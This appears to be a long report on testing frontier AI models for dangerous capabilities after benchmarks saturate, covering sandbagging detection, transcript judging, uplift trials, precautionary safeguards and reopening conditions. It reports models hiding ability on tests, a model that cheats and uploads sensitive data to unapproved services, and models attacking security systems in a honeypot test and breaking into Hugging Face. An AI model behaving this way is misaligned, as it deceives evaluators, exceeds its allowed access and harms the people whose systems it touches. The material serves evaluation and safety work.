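A model may also fail because it refuses to try. To tell refusal from inability, evaluators can ask the developer for a version without refusal training. Only the developer can supply this version, and it is more hazardous to handle than the public model. The Claude models that got into real computer systems during tests were running without cyber safeguards. The two versions may differ in skill as well as willingness, so evaluators should run some harmless tasks on both before assuming that a result from one applies to the other.

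Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a model that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the skill. Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 by reading transcripts and comparing versions from different points in training, but these checks could miss a model that sandbags subtly and consistently. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on correct solutions to a few tasks and test it on the others. If a few examples greatly improve its score, the model probably had the skill already, since so little training is unlikely to teach something complicated from scratch. After longer training, it is hard to tell whether the model already had the skill or just learned it.

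That ambiguity matters less when evaluators are trying to rule out a dangerous capability. They want to know whether anyone could get dangerous performance out of the model, and someone who stole it could run the same training. They should therefore count the higher score, whatever caused the earlier failure. The cause matters more when they decide whether to trust the model's other results.

Evaluators can also compare related skills. If a model writes complex ordinary software but fails to write simple exploits, they should look for a reason. The reason may be innocent, such as the developer having removed hacking material from the training data.

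Some evidence suggests that models could sandbag selectively if they were inclined to. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 investigation of 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This doesn't show that models use the knowledge to hide anything, but evaluators can no longer safely assume that a model won't know what they are measuring.

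### Reading the transcripts

If a model has passed nearly every task, its transcripts still show how it did so. Two models might both get full marks even though one found the flaw in a program immediately and the other tried a dozen wrong ideas first.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tested whether such differences predict how models will do on harder tasks. The researchers recreated saturation from historical results by grouping models by the half-year of their release and using each group to make predictions about the next. They classed a task as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all solved it. They then tried to estimate the newer models' ability using only transcripts in which those models solved saturated tasks.

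The researchers used each model's results on the remaining, harder tasks to calculate its ability, which they treated as the right answer. They did this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. The main experiment covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

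The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts for evidence of which model is more capable. The researchers calibrated these comparisons against the earlier models, whose ability they already knew. Pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26 across the 16 targets, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Three simpler methods, including scoring each transcript separately, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline overall.

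| Domain | Error from saturated scores alone | Error with pairwise judging | Statistically significant improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 | No |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 | No |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | Yes |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of 5.3. The typical miss shrank by less, from about 1.2 points on the ability scale to about 0.5. The baseline was easy to beat because it left out half a year of progress. Every model had a perfect score on the saturated tasks, so the baseline gave each new model the average ability of the previous group. An evaluator who extended the recent trend might have come closer, so the comparison doesn't show how much transcripts add to an ordinary forecast.

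The method is still attractive for cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench, one of the benchmarks in that domain, so evaluators could apply the method to transcripts they already have. They need no new tasks, only transcripts from earlier models of known ability and the computing power to run the comparisons. The method also remained accurate for models much more capable than the strongest one used for calibration.

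Outside evaluators may lack the access they need, because companies often withhold a model's reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the cybersecurity transcripts, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75. Removing the model's tool use raised the error by a similar amount. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on six closed models with their reasoning hidden, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on coding.

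It also failed badly on a new kind of model, introduced in early 2025, that reasons at length before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the mathematical ability of five of these new models by 2.1 to 3.0 points. The mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text only roughly halved the error, so the unfamiliar format explains only part of it.

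This failure is dangerous because it understates what a model can do, and it happened when capabilities had just jumped. An evaluator could reasonably use pairwise judging to decide which models need a closer look, but shouldn't use a low estimate to rule out dangerous capabilities, particularly when the developer has changed how it trains its models.

### Building harder tests

In early 2026, it was unclear whether anyone could build harder tests quickly enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member noted that AI agents had already carried out some very well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. The staff member predicted that METR's evaluation team might struggle to produce similar software tasks that could measure agents through the end of the year.

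Evaluators need to know how hard a longer task is before they can use it, and they usually find out by paying people to do it. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were all double the true times, a horizon in that range could also be double its true value. METR found that horizons doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards, so that error would be as large as about three months of real improvement.

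Changing the tasks can also change the apparent trend. When METR enlarged the suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It found these shifts by re-estimating 14 older models with the new suite. Any evaluator who replaces a saturated test should do the same, so that readers can tell whether a higher result comes from a more capable model or from the change of test.

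In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Besides longer tasks, the update included some that required judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding. The models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

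These results help to answer the complaint that METR measured only tidy tasks. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A suite of longer coding tasks could therefore show rapid progress towards automated AI research without measuring the skills that limit it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

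Open-ended tasks, unlike coding tasks, require experts to grade every answer. The experts may also disagree, since, as Lee points out, people can finish a task and still dispute whether they did it well. A test on which no model produces anything useful leaves plenty of room to measure future progress, but it can't distinguish today's models from one another. Evaluators could add easier versions, such as asking a model to improve a flawed evaluation, to detect progress before a model can do the whole task.

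Evaluators can also make a test harder by linking many skills into one long attack, as AISI did with The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Opus 4.6 had solved every Cybench challenge Anthropic ran, but it completed an average of only 16 steps in The Last Ones.

A long chain can separate models that would look almost identical on short tasks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish the network 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview did at first, and 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time, as its later version did. On a test of single steps, evaluators could easily dismiss that difference as noise. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks.

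Ten attempts per version are still very few. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, their success counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time by chance. The completions alone are therefore weak evidence that the later version was better at this network. Evaluators can learn more from each attempt by also comparing how many steps it completed and where it stopped. They could also run more attempts, but the results would still apply to a single network.

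Some tests have no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", which compares how much improvement people and AI agents achieve for the same money. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

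METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods produced estimates of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, which METR valued at about $2,500. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same gain, and the agent is the better value only below that budget.

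The results ranged from $0 to $3,300. Careful checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original.

Better models can keep scoring higher on this test until the task runs out of possible improvements, so evaluators don't need to keep adding questions. The dollar figure is much less reliable than the measured speed. METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of the human work is very uncertain, partly because contributors spend most of their time on ideas that don't work. The contest also covers one narrow part of AI research, and volunteers had already found many of the easier improvements.

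### Testing people with the model

A model can score well on biology questions without helping a novice in a laboratory. An uplift trial directly measures how much the model helps, but it requires participants, supervision and a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 compared novices with and without access to models from mid-2025. It had 153 participants. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the group with a model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without. If the groups were about the same size, four people succeeded with a model and five succeeded without one.

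With so few successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect on the main outcome, so the models may still have made a difference. By the usual approximation, two groups of this size have an 80% chance of revealing a difference if the model more than triples the success rate, from 6.6% to about 23%, but they would usually miss a doubling.

A pooled estimate put novices' success rate with a model at 1.4 times the rate without one, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have made novices somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful. The result is evidence against a tripling, but the effect could still be large enough to worry a biosecurity expert.

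A larger trial could have narrowed this range, since the width of such an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants. If the estimate had stayed at 1.4, the trial would have needed about 540 people for the interval to rule out the possibility of no effect. A better main outcome might reduce the number needed. When only about one person in 16 succeeds, the others add little to the comparison unless the trial also records how far each of them got.

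By the time the trial appeared, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6, and developers have released several stronger models since. More participants would not have made the result current. A developer who cites the trial as evidence about a newer model must argue that it gives novices no more practical help than the models tested in the trial did. The trial can't support that argument, and it doesn't show that newer models are dangerous either, so the verdict for them is "not tested", at least by this method.

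Evaluators could reuse the trial's design to test a newer model. This would save some planning, and they could use the earlier results to estimate how many people succeed without help. But they would still need to recruit a new comparison group, because later participants may differ from the original ones, and search engines and other ordinary tools may have improved.

When people refuse to work without AI, evaluators can compare two models instead. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a November 2026 pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Nobody had to give up AI, and because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back work they would rather do with a particular model.

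The comparison measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much AI helps in total. If an earlier trial found that the older model raised output by a factor of 1.4, and the new trial found a further factor of 1.5, the combined effect would be a factor of 2.1. That calculation requires similar people and tasks in both trials, and the result includes the uncertainty from both. If the earlier estimate was as uncertain as the one in the biology trial, the combined estimate would be at least as uncertain. The comparison is more useful for detecting a sudden jump between models, which may be all a developer needs to know to decide whether to run a larger trial.

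### Using evidence from real work

Developers can see what happens when their own staff use the model, and no test designer can fully reproduce what they learn from this. This evidence is particularly relevant to automated AI research, because the people whose work a model might automate are already using it.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks are a poor guide to the automation of AI R&D. Most concentrate on software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. A model that scores well may also fail to raise productivity if it is awkward to fit into everyday work. They propose metrics that include capability tests, staff surveys, the share of research spending that goes on capital, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which an AI system subverts its instructions.

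A company can fairly easily count its researchers or add up its computing use, but it takes much more work to go back over old decisions and find the AI errors that human reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each one is ambiguous alone. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work are rising, that is more worrying than either change by itself.

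OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

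These rates are well below what benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents complete 80% of real work tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the companies' models are 41 times the real-work figure at Google and 33 times the one at OpenAI, and he argues that the gap is growing.

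Part of the gap comes from how people measure human time. METR's figures are for skilled programmers who don't know the project, and Naam notes that an expert who does might work up to ten times faster. He argues that the rest may come from the messiness of real work, where researchers give vague instructions and some parts of the job exist only in their heads.

Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how much research AI can take over today. It is much less useful for ruling out a dangerous capability, because records of ordinary use can understate what a model could do for someone determined. Employees asking for help with their work aren't trying to get the model's best performance, and they may stop after one failure. An attacker can write a clear goal, discard failed attempts and keep going.

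Spending is even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day in October, up 62% in a month, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. This shows that researchers find the agents worth using, or at least that the company allows the spending, but not how much faster research is going. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. Outsiders also depend on AI companies for the figures. Even when METR investigated AI's effect on research inside Anthropic, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls most informative.

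Developers can get some evidence from real use before they release a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had GPT-5.6 Sol respond instead. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the new model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

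This method gives evaluators more realistic material than invented prompts, with little extra effort for a company that already has the conversations. OpenAI used it here to study the model's behaviour, not the limit of its abilities. Few ordinary users ask for help with a cyberattack, so evaluators would learn little from replaying their requests about whether the model could carry one out. The new model may also face situations that never came up with the old one, especially if people give it longer and riskier jobs.

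Incidents can be stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than any planned test. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, evaluators no longer had to ask whether success in a simulated network would carry over to a real one, at least for that target. They still had to work out how much the models had done without help and how well defended the systems were. An incident also comes without a count of failed attempts, so it can show that an attack is possible but not how reliably a model can repeat it.

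The absence of incidents supports ruling out a dangerous capability only if the model had enough opportunities to cause one and somebody would have noticed. A company therefore has little evidence if it has just started using the model, or if it keeps poor logs, however long it has used the model.

### Matching the test to the obstacle

Evaluators can save money by choosing a test that addresses the reason the last one stopped being informative. For example, they would waste money by giving a model more tokens on a benchmark it has already saturated, or by switching to a harder benchmark when the model is cheating.

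| Obstacle | Where to start | If that isn't enough | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is too easy | Compare transcripts of solved tasks with those of earlier models | Longer or open-ended tasks, a multi-step simulation, or a test without a maximum score | Whether success carries over to messier work or defended targets |
| The threshold has no testable definition | Write down which results would count as above and below it | The trial or real-work measure closest to the harm | How to classify a result between the two marks |
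| The real task is off limits | Harmless versions of the difficult steps | A randomized trial with safe laboratory work, or a tester with the necessary clearance | Whether someone could complete the whole dangerous task |
| The model's conduct spoils the result | Close loopholes and use a version without refusal training | Fine-tune on correct solutions, and make the test more realistic | Whether the model is still hiding some ability |
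| No comparison group is left | Randomly assign people to an older or newer model | Records of ordinary work, alongside other measures of automation | The total effect compared with no AI |
| Time or money ran out | Analyse the transcripts and partial results already collected | Finish the tasks most likely to change the decision, or pass them to another tester | Anything that depends on tests nobody has run |

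## Applying safeguards while a capability is unresolved, and reopening the question

Even a well-chosen test can take months, and a developer usually has to decide what to do with a model before the results arrive. Suppose the network-attack model failed all 60 runs on its six simulated networks, and the developer wants to rule out a success rate above 5%. The results rule out only rates above about 25%, so the question is unresolved. The developer has four main options, which differ in who has to prove what.

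| Option | Burden of proof | What happens if the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed | The developer must show that the model is below the threshold before using lighter safeguards | Unneeded safeguards slow or block legitimate work |
| Keep a rule-out on weaker evidence | Anyone who wants stronger safeguards must show that the model is dangerous | A dangerous model has safeguards that are too weak |
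| Limit access | The developer must justify each new group of users | Useful work doesn't happen, or an approved user turns out to be malicious |
| Halt development until a test exists | The developer must produce an adequate test before continuing | A harmless model is delayed, perhaps indefinitely |

In precautionary treatment, a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold because it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. With the invented costs used earlier, this is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 11.

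Precautionary treatment also shifts the burden of uncertainty onto people who doubt that AI is dangerous. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director, explained why these sceptics could still accept if-then commitments. If they are right, the tests find nothing and the developer doesn't have to do anything. This reasoning no longer holds when tests stop being conclusive, since a sceptic may be right that a model is harmless and still have to accept safeguards because nobody could prove it.

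A developer that continues to rule out a capability on weaker evidence puts the burden of proof on people who suspect danger. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below a threshold, and Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to rule out automated AI research for Opus 4.6. This can be reasonable if several kinds of evidence agree. But some weaker evidence is nearly always available, so a developer that always accepts it will require less proof as its models become too capable for its tests to measure.

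Limiting access works best when the danger comes from customers. It does little to prevent someone from stealing the model, or the model from misbehaving inside the company. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic did not give an unresolved test as its reason, but a developer could hold back a model in the same way while waiting for a test result.

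Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, promised in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy to halt further development if its models passed set scores on coding benchmarks before it had adequate dangerous capability evaluations. The halt would last until the evaluations were ready. Such a promise gives a company a strong reason to build tests early, and ordinary benchmarks are an easy way to get early warning. But Magic would decide which tests were adequate, and if the only adequate test was too dangerous to run, development could never resume under a literal reading of the promise.

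### Precautionary ratings since 2025

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an early example of applying safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and had released all its earlier models under the second, ASL-2. ASL-3 adds protection against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. It also adds filters to stop people with basic technical training from getting substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

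Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than that model on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

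Soon after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to prepare the safeguards, before it knew whether the next model would need them. It wanted to be ready in time and expected the first version of the safeguards to need a lot of improvement. It treated the question of whether Opus 4 needed them as open, continued to evaluate the model, and wrote that it might return to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

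Nine months later, the biology tests were still inconclusive, and Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in a post about rewriting its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials finish.

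OpenAI used the same approach in biology. In June 2025, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding testing as its models approached the High threshold. In July, it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the product as High for biological and chemical risk, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It continued testing later models and gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in August.

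In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cyber, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI then strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch and kept testing. Before Astra, it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, so it had a recent comparison for Astra's results and was still checking for the Critical threshold.

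### What settled the Astra case

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. While it continued testing, it isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and used automated monitors to check the model's reasoning for signs of risky actions. The monitoring covered training, evaluation and ordinary internal use.

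Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing benchmark, couldn't settle whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. The benchmark uses known vulnerabilities, while the threshold is mainly about finding and exploiting unknown ones. OpenAI was also concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI therefore built a new benchmark from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. This finding was better evidence, because Astra couldn't have memorised vulnerabilities that nobody had published.

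In the expert-led tests, besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra combined several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

Even these results don't exactly match the threshold, which requires a model to exploit "many" hardened systems without human intervention. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system, and didn't say in its announcement how much the experts had guided the model. But a model that can exploit two well-protected products can probably exploit others. If OpenAI was wrong, it applied stronger safeguards than it needed, which is less dangerous than applying safeguards that are too weak.

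OpenAI resolved the open verdict on Astra within 25 days, but it did so by ruling the capability in, which is usually easier than ruling it out. One working exploit is strong evidence that a model can write exploits, and testers can safely produce one on their own machines. In biology, no responsible tester can produce the equivalent demonstration, because it would be a weapon.

If it is unresolved whether a model has a dangerous cyber capability, evaluators should try straight away to demonstrate it. In biology, the question may stay unresolved until a stronger model replaces the one under test, so the developer should design its temporary safeguards as though they were permanent.

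### What company policies require when the answer is unclear

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained at the time that it had to apply the higher safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

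According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic could continue without a conclusive test as long as it had those safeguards, whereas Magic promised to wait for the test.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It stopped specifying a list of safeguards for each future level and instead described the kind of argument a developer should make that the risk is contained. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, handles doubt differently depending on the danger:

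- **Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.** Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. An unresolved test makes no difference to this commitment.
- **Automated AI research.** Anthropic commits to delay development or deployment only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a significant lead over competitors and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. These commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. An unresolved result doesn't activate them.
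- **Models used only inside the company.** Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed. Here it doesn't have to conclude that the model has crossed a threshold.

So when it is unclear whether a model can automate research, the policy can require Anthropic to publish an analysis but not to delay. It adds that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but leaves that decision to the company.

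Anthropic says it made the change because a careful developer can't make the world safe by stopping on its own. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Painter had described a similar problem a year earlier. Early proposals for these policies let a developer continue if it believed that stopping would be worse, but only if it told the authorities that the risk was intolerably high and argued for government intervention.

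Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the rewritten policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He points out that Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders mostly have to trust the company. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it explains only why the company won't promise to stop in every case, not why a delay should require a finding that the model is over the threshold. Anthropic could have kept doubt as the trigger and still made its response depend on what competitors were doing.

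Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper testing if it needs more evidence before recommending a verdict. OpenAI presented its precautionary High ratings as a choice, so an unclear test did not automatically lead to them.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, aiming to catch a model before it reaches that level. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response, but does not automatically apply the full safeguards.

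Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. The scores cover only written policies, so a company with a weak policy might still act cautiously.

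The wording of a framework can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to fine a company for failing to pause if it had promised only to consider pausing.

### Whether precaution makes further testing pointless

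The history of Opus 4 gives some support to the objection that testing is pointless once safeguards are in place. Anthropic left open a return to ASL-2, but later found the ASL-3 safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost and committed to keeping them regardless of further test results.

Developers that apply safeguards as a precaution still need to test for the next threshold. OpenAI first applied its High cyber safeguards as a precaution in February, and six months later it had a model, Astra, that might be Critical. If it had stopped testing for cyber capabilities in February, it could have released Astra with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this by requiring the company to rule out the need for ASL-4 before it released a model under ASL-3.

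Developers also need test results to decide how broad the safeguards should be. Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters covered only biological weapons. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger came from help with long processes that require repeated conversations, so the filters were not meant to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. If tests showed that one answer from a new model could get an attacker past the hardest step, Anthropic would need to design the filters differently.

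The same is true of jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, which makes them unlikely to help an attacker. To judge whether a jailbreak is dangerous, a red team has to test how well the jailbroken model performs the dangerous task, not just whether it answers.

Precaution also burdens legitimate users, and only further evidence can justify removing that burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could slow, pause or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Flagged tasks sent through OpenAI's interface for software developers would simply stop.

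Developers may find it too hard to prove that a model is safe enough for them to remove a safeguard completely. They can often relax it for particular users instead, as Anthropic does when it exempts vetted organisations from some of its filters. Capability tests can help developers decide which restrictions to lift for those users.

A result can also influence people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade other developers and governments to act together, but found that its own uncertainty left it with only a weak case. A test that would not change Anthropic's safeguards might therefore still help a government decide whether every developer should have them.

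### A decision record with reopening conditions

Once a model is released with safeguards, nobody has an urgent reason to return to an unresolved verdict. A developer can address this by setting reopening conditions in advance, which are events or dates that restart a closed evaluation. The record below is for the network-attack model, and its details are invented.

| Entry | Decision |
|---|---|
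| Capability and threshold | Takes over a company network with no active defenders, without human help, in more than 5% of attempts |
| Model and dates | Version 1, tested 11–22 January |
| Test | Six simulated networks, ten runs on each, 10 million tokens per run, standard hacking tools |
| Result | No takeovers; the upper bound is 16% or 24%, depending on the statistical method; progress was still rising at the token limit |
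| Verdict | Unresolved after testing |
| Reasons | Too few networks, and too few tokens |
| Safeguards for now | Those for a model over the threshold; only vetted security teams can use its hacking skills |
| Evidence that would lift them | No takeovers in one run on each of 60 different networks, at 100 million tokens per run, with evidence that the networks are at least as easy as real ones |
| Evidence that would raise them | Any takeover of a network with active defenders |
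| Person responsible | A named executive, with a named deputy |

The record lists the results that would lead the developer to tighten or relax the safeguards, so the developer can't easily decide afterwards that a result was good enough. The conditions for reopening the question need to be just as detailed.

| Condition | What sets it off | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or fine-tuning | A new set of tools or further training raises the average number of steps completed by 10% | Repeats the test within two weeks |
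| A cheaper test | The price of building 54 more networks falls below $500,000 | Builds them and runs the larger test |
| An incident | The model, or someone using it, gains unauthorised access to a real system | Restricts access the same day and starts a review |
| A stronger successor | A new model completes more steps on average than this one | Tests the new model before release, without reusing the old verdict |
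| A fixed date | 22 July arrives | Repeats the test, even if nothing else has changed |

A developer that reopened its record only for new models would miss changes in tools, which can also affect what a model can do. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and on 29 September added a section to its system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). An agent that works continuously may manage tasks that the same model couldn't finish in a short session.

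Improvements can also build up gradually. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to require a comprehensive reassessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after a model's main training. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. A developer that relies only on the 10% condition should compare each new score with the original one, because comparing it only with the previous score could miss several smaller improvements.

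Reopening an evaluation when the test's price falls below a set limit keeps it from staying closed because of an outdated price. Prices can fall quickly if another evaluator publishes a set of networks or computers become able to generate realistic ones. The developer should base the limit on how much the result would be worth to it, and someone has to check the price occasionally.

An incident can give evaluators a reason to reopen an evaluation and a design for the next test. Painter suggested that companies might need to use incident reports or data on how people use a model as triggers, because it was getting harder to build tasks that models fail. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation under way at the time and used them in a "honeypot" test, where a model could either work on its assigned task or attack the surrounding security systems.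 GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests in the simulated benchmark, while Astra never did. This test measured how the models were inclined to act. For a capability record, evaluators would instead rebuild the systems that the model broke into and count how often it could do so again.

Defining how much stronger a successor must be to reopen the question is hard. Anthropic's July policy requires a published risk analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed, and Anthropic decides what is significant. A threshold based on the number of completed steps is easier to check, though it could miss a model that is better at some other part of an attack.

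Scheduled reviews catch anything the other conditions miss, but they shouldn't be too frequent. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment every three months. It changed this to six months after finding that teams were concentrating on running frequent evaluations instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. Its current policy requires a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

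The developer also has to decide in advance what happens if it misses the date. If the verdict stays in force, the developer could save money by ignoring the deadline. In this record, the verdict would change to "not tested" for the current version and tools, and the safeguards would stay on until someone finished the testing. If the developer had ruled the capability out, the same change would require it to add safeguards, which gives it a much stronger reason to test on time.

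Developers will sometimes have good reasons to change the conditions. When they do, they should keep the old wording and date and explain each change. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

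## Judging the claim when the developer is its own evaluator

In most of the cases so far, the company that built the model also chose the tests, set the pass marks and decided what the results meant. That company loses money if the results delay a release. Even an honest company can make a worse decision than the public would want, because it bears only part of the harm if it is wrong.

### Who bears the loss

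In the earlier example, a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its network-attack model is over a threshold. Needless safeguards cause a loss of 10, and a missed danger causes a loss of 100. Without a test, the developer should add safeguards, because the expected loss is 7 with them and 30 without them.

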